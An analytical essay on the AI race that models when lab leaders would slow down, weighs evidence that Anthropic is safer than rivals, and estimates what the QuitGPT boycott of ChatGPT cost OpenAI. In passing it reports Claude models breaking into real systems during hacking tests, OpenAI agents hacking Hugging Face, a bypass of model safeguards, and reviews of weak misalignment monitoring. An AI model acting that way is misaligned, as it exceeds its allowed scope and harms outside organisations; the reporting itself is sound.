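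The same inequality leads to something like Appendix A. With Gan's figures, a lab with a 90% chance of winning loses about 0.7 percentage points by waiting a month. If its rivals are 10 points more dangerous, the month has to make its own AI only 0.075 points safer to justify the wait, about a seventh of what a lab in a close race would need. If its rivals are just as safe, the required improvement is zero. Anthropic has promised to wait in roughly the cases where someone with these beliefs would want to wait anyway.

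The inequality doesn't include lost customers or bad headlines. A leader who reasoned purely in this way would regret a boycott but consider it worth enduring and carry on. A boycott that hurt the lab's chances could even make its leader slightly less willing to wait, because safety work is worth less to a lab that is less likely to win. If the chance of winning fell from a third to a sixth, the extra month would have to make the lab's AI 0.63 points safer, instead of 0.5, to justify the wait.

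Real leaders care about money and reputation too, and they answer to investors and staff who may not share their beliefs. For them, the concession test becomes

*P ≥ C + D*

Here *P* is the cost of holding out and *C* the commercial cost of complying, as before. *D* is the amount the leader would give up to avoid handing the lead to someone worse. Nobody outside the lab can measure *D*, and the leader may never have put a number on it. But outsiders can argue about what it depends on, such as whether the rivals would carry on and whether they are more dangerous. *D* also falls to zero if a common rule delays every dangerous rival by the same amount.

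*D* is close to zero for a demand that takes no time, since complying doesn't affect who wins. Even for a leader who holds all four claims, the race is no reason to refuse to publish a test result or release former staff from a gag clause. Karnofsky wanted "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and he thought embarrassment was a strong incentive when the goal was achievable. His example was Anthropic's work on stopping users from tricking its models into helping with biological and chemical weapons. The company had publicly committed to strong protections, and he believed this pushed many busy teams to build protections they would not otherwise have built. He did not believe that a policy like this would lead any frontier company to slow its development significantly and unilaterally.

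## Test whether the belief in being the safest lab holds up

*D*, the amount a leader would give up to keep the lead from someone worse, depends partly on the factual claim that a rival's victory would be more dangerous than the lab's own. Outsiders can check whether that claim is true and ask whether the leader believes it. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other, because a leader may sincerely believe a false claim, or may repeat a true one for commercial reasons without believing it.

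### They can't all be right

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) complained in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American lab thinks it must win because only it would deploy the technology morally. That overstates what some leaders have said. Hassabis, for example, has not argued in recent interviews that Google DeepMind should win. But if the heads of five labs each believed theirs was the safest, at least four would be wrong.

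The race belief can survive even if a lab isn't the safest, because the lab only needs to be safer than whoever would win in its place. Suppose four labs each score 90 out of 100 for safety and a fifth scores 10. Each of the four has rivals that average 70, so all four can truthfully say that they are safer than their average competitor. Showing that the labs can't all be the safest therefore does less to refute the race belief than it seems to.

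Research on competition gives another reason for doubt. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo paid people to decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. More people entered in rounds where skill decided how the entrants ranked than in rounds where chance did. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that the experiment would reward skill, apparently because they forgot that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. AI founders have selected themselves in a similar way, since someone who doubted that they would be more careful than Google had less reason to start a rival.

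The bias can also run in the other direction. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that people overrate themselves against competitors at easy tasks and underrate themselves at hard ones, because they know their own performance better than anyone else's. Making powerful AI safe is hard, so lab leaders might underrate their own labs. But a leader who sees a large safety team every day and almost nothing of a rival's will probably find their own more impressive. These experiments are a reason to look for outside evidence, but they can't replace it because none of them involved the head of an AI lab.

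### What outsiders have found

The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The panel still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile attack on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

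Anthropic's leaders can fairly cite this ranking to support their belief. But a ranking doesn't measure how far apart the companies are, so the best lab may be only slightly less dangerous than the next. The experts thought the whole industry was failing to deal with threats to human survival, as Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reports. Outside graders also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that publishes more may look safer than an equally careful one that publishes little.

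METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers Anthropic's claim that its July models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

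This matters for the race belief because if a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, a rival's equally capable model is safe for the same reason. To claim that the world is better off when Anthropic wins, its leaders need evidence that their safeguards will still work once its models can do serious harm. Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence insufficient. They describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

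METR got much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because the evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that might speed them up. Withholding this evidence is sensible in a race, but it makes the main justification for racing harder to test.

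Not everyone trusts METR to do the testing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it, and objects that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. These ties are a good reason to discount METR's reassurances more than its criticisms, since they are more likely to make METR too kind than too harsh.

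The labs' accidents are another source of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth until August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

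Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly because they dismissed signs that the systems were real. It had told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that statement. In August it also raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, but its first account of its safety was too favourable.

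OpenAI had a worse accident, in which hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, puts Anthropic's better record down partly to luck. In his view, competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety because falling behind costs too much. (Benton was about to join METR, so he is also an example of the ties that worry Gyges.)

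Anthropic is probably safer than its average rival by the measures outsiders can see. I know of no good estimate of how much safer, and the size of that gap determines whether Anthropic should race.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The claim that transformative AI will arrive whatever one lab does is a version of an old excuse, which philosophers call the replaceability argument. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons because someone else would do the work anyway. If only consequences matter and the replacement would do exactly the same work, it is hard to say what harm the scientist has done.

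Glover thought this excuse succeeds less often than people suppose, partly because it leaves out side effects, such as the example that a refusal sets. He also separated it from a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit has noticeably hurt anyone, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if nobody can feel that share.

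Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If each of five labs races because the other four would race anyway, each may be right about the others, but together the five create the race. On Parfit's view, a lab leader can't escape blame by considering only their own lab's effect. The objection is also useful in practice because it points towards a common rule.

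Bernard Williams had described a case closer to the race belief in 1973, in a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George, an unemployed chemist, objects to chemical and biological warfare. A laboratory that does research on such warfare offers him a job, and if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams replied that this ignores George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

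A lab leader who cares mainly about results may find Williams unconvincing, but should still be bothered by how the comparison with George fails. George would do good by working more slowly than the zealot, while a lab can keep a reckless rival from winning only by working at least as fast. The lab therefore has to copy some of the zeal that made the rival dangerous.

The excuse also assumes that competitors would fill the whole gap. Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing labs cuts its research almost to nothing. The other two slow down as well, reducing the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is substantial, though only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. If the first lab instead cuts its research share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68%.

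This result depends on the size of the prize. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down slightly when the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up slightly when it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that business. Gan also assumes that all the labs are equally dangerous, so the calculation addresses the claim that restraint is pointless but not the claim that a more dangerous lab would win.

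### How much safer would the lab have to be?

The break-even calculation below extends Gan's model and uses his numbers to estimate when hurrying is good for safety, a question he doesn't address. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

Imagine a leader who cares only about whether the future goes well. Arriving a month sooner makes the lab likelier to win, which helps if a rival would handle the technology worse. It also adds to the hazard that everyone faces before anyone has won. Hurrying is worthwhile only if

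*rise in chance of winning × safety gap > added hazard × average chance of a good future*

The safety gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how likely the future is to go well if this lab wins and how likely it is if a rival does. It covers only what happens after the takeoff, since a catastrophe during the takeoff destroys everything no matter which lab is ahead. The average is on the right because a catastrophe destroys less value if the future was likely to go badly anyway.

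With three evenly matched labs and κ at 0.075, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. The table generously assumes that the lab's own victory would certainly go well.

| Leader's estimate of catastrophe during takeoff | Hazard added by hurrying one month | Safety gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.75% | 79 points |
| 25% | 0.57% | 28 points |
| About 5% | 0.1% | 6 points |

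Each of the first two hazards is the value of a month in one of Gan's two scenarios, divided by three to give one lab's share. The last is the second hazard, roughly scaled down.

In the first row, hurrying is justified only if a rival's victory would go well no more than 21% of the time. Few people think that badly of their competitors. (Without the average on the right, the required gap would be an impossible 165 points, but that calculation assumes the future at risk is certain to be good.) In the last row, hurrying is justified even if a leader thinks a rival is only a little worse.

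The argument for racing is therefore strongest for someone who thinks moving fast is fairly safe. Lab leaders tend to make this argument while warning of catastrophe, which weakens it. To justify racing, a leader who puts the danger of the takeoff at 25% has to believe that a rival's victory would be at least 28 percentage points less likely to go well than their own, and should be able to explain why.

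Even a gap of 28 points may be too low, because the table uses a κ of 0.075 throughout. When Gan fits his model to a 25% risk, κ falls to about 0.01, so a head start hardly affects who wins and the gap needed rises to about 96 points. A larger κ strengthens the case for racing. Doubling κ to 0.15 lowers the gap needed in the first row from 79 points to 53.

The gap is also an average over the rivals who would gain. If one of two equally placed rivals is as safe as the lab, the other has to be 56 points worse to produce an average of 28. This is a problem for a leader who mainly fears China, because if slowing down would mostly help another American lab, only a small part of the leader's lost chance of winning would go to a Chinese competitor.

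The same reasoning applies to dropping out. In Gan's calculation, a lab that almost stops its research raises the world's chance of surviving the takeoff from 25% to 43% and lowers its own chance of winning from a third to about 1%. Doing so is better for the world unless a rival's victory is about 70 percentage points less likely to go well than its own.

These sums are based on the assumption that the winner of Gan's commercial prize is also the lab that shapes the future, which may be wrong. They also leave out any influence a leading lab has over laws and its competitors' habits. Amodei puts great weight on that influence. In an October reply to a critic, he wrote that the "race to the top", in which a careful lab raises standards for everyone, works far better if that lab is at the frontier. If he is right, a smaller safety gap would be enough. But this holds only if the benefit comes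 from being ahead, and a close second might have nearly as much of it.

### What Anthropic has given up

Talk about safety costs little, so a leader's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. The two most discussed are both Anthropic's.

In 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth $200 million. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove some of its limits on how the military could use Claude. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) summarizes the dispute as one over autonomous decisions to kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and federal agencies banned its products. In late August a judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand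 Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

The contract was worth $100 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic had been earning the previous autumn. The blacklisting put much more revenue at risk, because companies that sell to the military might also have dropped Claude. Anthropic could presumably have avoided all this by giving way.

The motive may be commercial, since a public refusal to build killer robots may please customers and help recruit engineers. But in July Constantin reported on emails, later released by a court, in which Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, argued about the guardrails themselves. Private emails are harder to dismiss as advertising. However, Anthropic softened its tone soon after the blacklisting, and Techdirt found its March statement grovelling. The company has also never opposed military work in general. Amodei said that even the use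 reported in Iran would not have crossed its red lines, because a human made the final decision.

The other sacrifice was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. The commercial explanations are stronger here. Techdirt described the announcement as somewhere between appropriate caution and "the greatest marketing hype ever". Calling a model too dangerous to sell is a memorable way to advertise its power. Restricting access also stopped competitors from training their own models on Mythos's answers, and it hurt Anthropic's sales more than its position in the race.

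Anthropic also had reason to fear the government. In June, days after Anthropic released Mythos-class models more widely, the Trump administration put export controls on them because someone had bypassed their safeguards, and Anthropic had to shut off access. A purely selfish company might have waited for better safeguards to avoid that. But the wait used up part of Anthropic's short lead. By October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had nearly caught up with Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

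Amodei listed both decisions among nine that he said had cost the company money and improved safety. The list also included supporting a Californian safety law, refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control, and filtering biology questions so strictly that, by his account, biologists joke about it and competitors use it in their sales pitches. His critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, gave nine counterexamples, including computing deals worth $500 billion, the abandoned promise to pause, and Anthropic's comment in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz thought that the costs Amodei described were real but that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions.

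An act is evidence that a leader is sincere only to the extent that a cynical leader would have been less likely to do it. Suppose an observer starts at even odds, and thinks a sincere leader is three times as likely as a cynical one to refuse the Pentagon and one and a half times as likely to restrict Mythos. If the acts are independent evidence, the odds of sincerity rise to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. An observer who thinks the desire for a good reputation explains both acts should arrive at a probability well below that, because the second act then adds little evidence to the first.

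*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, suggests a more cynical reading of the warnings, in which Amodei wants regulation so burdensome that it would protect Anthropic from competitors. The bill that leaked in October doesn't fit this reading well, because critics attacked it for being too weak. But a company might also like a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones, so the leak doesn't rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part.

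These sacrifices suggest that Anthropic's leaders will give up money to prevent misuse of their models, but they don't test the race belief directly. A leader who sincerely fears a rival's victory and one who simply wants to win will both race, so their behaviour differs only in unusual situations. The sincere leader should be happy to share safety techniques with competitors, slow down when no dangerous rival is close, and accept a strict rule that binds everyone, while the ambitious one will find reasons to avoid all three.

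Leaders may also deceive themselves. Bengio says that for years he minimised warnings about AI, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the research he loved. A lab leader who did the same would pass any test of sincerity, but the belief would still have come from wanting to build the technology, and new evidence might not easily change it.

### Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio addressed his October essay to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams inside the labs are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, arguing that no country or company is ready to safely build the AI they are racing toward. He concluded that people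 who put safety first should leave the labs.

Bengio was also impatient with talk of inevitability. When Altman told the UN Security Council that humanity had a choice, Bengio replied that the heads of the labs do not act as if they believe that. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race with "almost resignation" and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

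Bengio has an interest of his own, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire such people. He also conceded that people have real reasons to stay at a lab, above all its information and resources.

The best reply builds on that concession. People who care about safety are spread unevenly across the industry, and they are the ones an appeal to conscience will move. If such an appeal emptied the safety teams at the most careful labs and left the least careful labs untouched, the race would go on at about the same pace with worse people in charge. Safety researchers also differ from Glover's weapons scientist, whose replacement does the same harm, because their replacements may do less good. Karnofsky describes many busy teams at Anthropic building protections against biological weapons, which suggests that insiders can achieve things that outsiders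 can't.

How convincing this is depends on what safety staff actually change. If METR is right that present models are safe mainly because of their limits, today's safety teams may not be responsible for much of today's safety, though their work could matter more as models improve. A researcher who can name a decision that went differently because of them has a good reason to stay. One who mostly makes the company look responsible may be helping its leaders to believe that they deserve to win. And nobody has to choose between a lab and silence. Benton left to evaluate labs from the outside, where he may be able to supply some of the evidence that the race belief lacks. (Departures can also slow a lab directly, which is a separate reason for a campaigner to care about them.)

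### Facing a sincere leader and a cynical one

A campaigner's best approach to a sincere leader is to challenge the belief that their lab is the safest. A boycott mainly makes such a leader poorer. Asking the leader to estimate how much danger an extra month of speed adds, and how much worse the future would be if the most likely rival won, would be more useful. Most leaders have probably never written these numbers down. If they don't meet the break-even condition, the leader has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on money. Independent comparisons of the labs' safety help for the same reason, especially if they measure the size of the gaps between labs as well as ranking them.

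For a cynical leader, *D* is zero, and the ordinary concession test applies. A safety reputation is then a commercial asset like any other, so a campaign can threaten it by publicising evidence that the lab is no more careful than its competitors.

Campaigners will rarely know whether a leader is sincere or cynical, and many leaders will be a mixture. One useful demand is a public promise to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals do the same under outside inspection. A sincere leader would give up almost nothing they care about by making this promise, whereas a cynic would lose the excuse for racing. A refusal isn't proof of cynicism, because a sincere leader may doubt that anyone could verify the deal. Campaigners can then ask what inspection would be good enough, and a leader who really wants a way out of the race should have an answer.

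## Measure the pressure in the same unit as the prize

The last thing to estimate is *P*, the amount a lab loses by holding out. Campaigners tend to count it in signatures, cancelled subscriptions and bad headlines, while the price of a month is a share of everything the lab hopes to be worth. To compare them, convert the damage into a loss of value and divide by the price of a month:

*longest delay a campaign can buy (in months) ≈ value the lab would save by conceding / price of a month*

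At the middle stake of $1.5 trillion, if each month of delay costs a lab 2.75% of the stake, a month's delay costs $41 billion. A campaign that threatens a loss of $4 billion can therefore offset the cost of about three days' delay.

### What bad publicity costs ordinary companies

Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they predicted how the company's shares would move given the rest of the market, then compared this with how the shares actually moved from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. They started before the protest because news of a planned protest often gets out early.

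On average, the shares did about 1% worse than predicted. Excluding the 68 protests that coincided with other big company news, such as layoffs or a lawsuit, the shortfall was between 0.4% and 1%, depending on how King and Soule averaged it. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, that would be a loss of $6 billion to $15 billion, equal to the value of four to eleven days.

The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Protests about the treatment of workers or consumers cost companies an extra four to five and a half percentage points, and each further paragraph in the newspaper cost about a tenth of a point. The number of marchers made no clear difference. Neither did calling a boycott at the same time, perhaps because investors had learned that most boycotts don't reduce sales. Companies that were already often in the news lost less, apparently because investors had made up their minds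 about them. That is discouraging for anyone protesting against OpenAI, which is almost always in the news. The study also followed companies for only five days after each protest, so it can't show whether the shares recovered or the company gave in.

Some boycotts reduce sales. In April 2023 Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservative drinkers stopped buying the beer. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, found that sales fell 28% over the next three months, with the largest falls in Republican counties. The most affected households cut their purchases by an estimated 34% to 37% and replaced only about half of the missing Bud Light with other beer. Sales in Democratic counties kept falling later. In Harvard Business Review, Liaukonyte and her colleagues attributed this to shops and distributors,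 which had probably given Bud Light less shelf space.

Bud Light's owner, AB InBev, sells many other beers, so the company lost much less. MASB, an American body that sets standards for measuring the value of marketing, calculated that AB InBev's shares fell 3.1% in the first month while a benchmark rose 2.3%. The company lost $4.3 billion of market value, or $7.5 billion relative to the benchmark. Shares in its competitor Molson Coors rose 17%.

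A call for a boycott can also backfire. In 2020, opponents of President Trump called for a boycott of the food company Goya after its chief executive praised him. Trump's supporters bought more instead. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not buy significantly less.

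Tesla is the best recent example of very large losses. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many American sales Tesla lost because of Elon Musk's politics after he bought Twitter in October 2022. It compares monthly new-car registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before the purchase, Tesla sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. That trend reversed soon afterwards, while people in Democratic counties kept buying more electric and hybrid cars from other makers.

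Gillingham and colleagues estimated Tesla's lost sales through April 2025 in two ways. They got 1.02 million by assuming that the old trend would have continued, and 1.26 million by using competitors' cars as the comparison. By these estimates, Tesla sold 40% to 45% fewer cars than it otherwise would have, and the shortfall reached about 60% in the first three months of 2025. Both estimates assume that Musk's politics had no net effect on sales to Republicans, which fits the surveys. Almost every lost buyer seems to have chosen another company's electric or hybrid car.

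Few companies could lose customers on this scale. Democrats were Tesla's best customers, and the share who viewed Musk negatively rose from 28% in 2021 to 92% in March 2025. Even so, Musk became more political as the losses grew. He gave $300 million to Republican candidates in 2024 and then led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. A leader with strong convictions can accept a commercial loss far larger than most campaigns could threaten.

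### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a loose group of activists, started its boycott before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, out of anger at political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. At that stage, about 17,000 people had signed pledges saying they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions or would do so. In February QuitGPT promised on its website to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's own election fund.

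The Pentagon deal brought in far more people. On 27 February 2026 (the 28th in some reports), hours after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the military's classified network. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, of what happened next.

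| US figures | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on 28 February, against the day before | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily users on 28 February, against the day before | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| Daily users on 1 March, against the day before | Down 5% | Up 8% |
| Website visits on 1 March, against the previous week | Down 17% | Up 6% |

The most widely quoted figure was a 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February, compared with the day before. This makes the boycott sound bigger than it was, because very few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in a thousand normally did so, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. The 13% fall in daily users is more informative, but part of it probably came from comparing a Saturday with a working Friday. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down 2%. On Monday 2 March, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide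 rose 3%.

Claude gained a lot by its own standards. It reached the top of Apple's US app chart on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its US daily users grew by about 27% over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio roughly held in the United States, and all of Claude's new users had abandoned ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.5% of its audience there. US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9%.

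The organisers' own numbers are much harder to interpret. On 2 March, *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) reported a count of more than 1.5 million people who had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a message about the boycott or signing up on the website. The count soon reached 2.5 million, according to Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. By June the count was four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

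TechRounder traced the 2.5 million to a banner on QuitGPT's website, which described it as an estimate from signatures, social media shares and app-use data. Signers could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. Someone who signed the pledge and also shared the message might have been counted twice. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports a claim by the website that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. Nobody has verified this number, and it is suspiciously similar to the campaign's earlier count of actions of every kind, but it is useful below as a generous guess.

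### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

OpenAI amended its agreement on 2 March to say that its AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The amendment also rules out deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies, which the first version had not mentioned. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

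These additions were real but left gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government can call accidental. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go for the government.

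OpenAI kept the clause that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It also kept the weapons clause, which bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that this gap doesn't matter in practice, because its models run only in the cloud and fully autonomous weapons would need them on board. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if the rules change. But weapons had been a major part of the dispute with Anthropic, and RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that Altman announced no change on them.

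The amendment took no time away from research, so the race gave OpenAI no reason to refuse it. The Pentagon was willing too, since it had told OpenAI that it did not plan to spy on Americans. OpenAI also seems to have acted on a forecast, because three days was too soon to know how many customers would stay away. We can't separate the boycott's influence from that of the press and other critics of the deal.

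OpenAI also refused to cancel its Pentagon deal. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototype contracts OpenAI and three other labs signed with the Pentagon in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, which is less than two days' revenue at OpenAI's current rate of sales. If its managers had thought that the boycott would cost billions and that cancelling the deal would stop it, they should have cancelled. They probably expected a much smaller loss and also put a high value on good relations with the government, which had just blacklisted Anthropic. Meeting a demand can therefore do a lab great harm without delaying its research.

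QuitGPT also made some progress on its original demand months later. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, an election fund that campaigns against strict regulation of AI. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that they gave the first $25 million and then decided not to give the rest. The boycott was only one of the pressures on them. OpenAI employees had donated more than $200,000 to a rival fund, and about a hundred Democratic campaign workers had urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. In a message to colleagues in June, Brockman said he felt terrible that the donations had become such a distraction for them. He wrote that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", which is weaker than the commitment QuitGPT had asked for. Like the amendment, this concession did not delay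 OpenAI, and it saved Brockman $25 million.

### Can the damage be seen in OpenAI's revenue?

OpenAI's revenue from July to September was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article attributes the growth to new models, lower prices and AI agents that automate customers' work. The boycott did not do enough lasting damage to stop OpenAI from growing.

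The boycott could still have done some damage earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the jump as a rebound from a period of slower growth, which may include the months just after the boycott. But competition from Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, could also have slowed OpenAI's growth.

Soon after the deal, The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* asked how many people would have to quit before the loss showed in OpenAI's revenue. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $60 a quarter, and OpenAI's revenue from April to June was about $6.8 billion. Cutting that by 1% would have required more than 1.1 million subscribers to leave before the quarter began and stay away throughout. The unverified 1.5 million would have cost OpenAI $90 million, or 1.3%.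 Nobody could pick out a loss of that size in a business that grew by half over the next three months.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The boycott is unlikely to be the cause, since it had peaked eight months before.

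### From subscribers to days of delay

Losing 1.5 million subscribers at $20 a month would cost OpenAI $360 million a year. In November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. At that multiple, the lost revenue is worth $9 billion, which is 0.9% of a $1 trillion stake and about a third of the value of a month in the race.

The multiple is only approximate. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revised its annualised revenue down from about $70 billion, partly because of an accounting change. With the older figure, the multiple would be 18 and the loss $6.4 billion. Investors probably also pay more for a dollar of revenue from a fast-growing business customer than for one from a ChatGPT subscriber, which would reduce the loss further.

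Sensor Tower's data lead to a similar estimate. According to Blake, business customers now supply just over half of OpenAI's revenue, which leaves roughly $25 billion a year from consumers. If consumer revenue fell 2%, in line with the weekly drop in US daily users, OpenAI would lose $500 million a year, worth $12.5 billion. That estimate is too high if users outside the United States didn't react or if the American users came back.

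At the middle stake of $1.5 trillion, $9 billion is worth about a week of delay, and at the high stake of $10 trillion it is worth one day. At the low stake of $250 billion, the lost subscribers are worth only $1.8 billion, or eight days of delay, because a lab worth $250 billion on revenue of $50 billion is valued at only five times its revenue. Using the $9 billion figure at the low stake would overstate the delay as almost six weeks.

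The table uses a multiple of five times revenue for the low stake and 25 times for the middle and high stakes. The multiple should arguably be higher still at the high stake, but a lab that expects to be worth $10 trillion expects most of that to come from AI doing the world's work, not from the people who pay for ChatGPT today. The table also values a month at 2.75% of the stake and assumes that every lost customer would return if the lab conceded and would otherwise stay away for good.

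| Size of the boycott | Lost revenue per year | Delay at the low stake | Delay at the middle stake | Delay at the high stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 subscribers, the early pledges | $4 million | 2 hours | 2 hours | Under an hour |
| 1.5 million subscribers, the unverified claim | $360 million | 8 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 4 million subscribers, as if every action were a cancellation | $960 million | 21 days | 18 days | 3 days |
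| 28% of consumer revenue, as with Bud Light | $7 billion | 5 months | 4 months | 19 days |
| 40% of consumer revenue, as with Tesla | $10 billion | 7 months | 6 months | 28 days |

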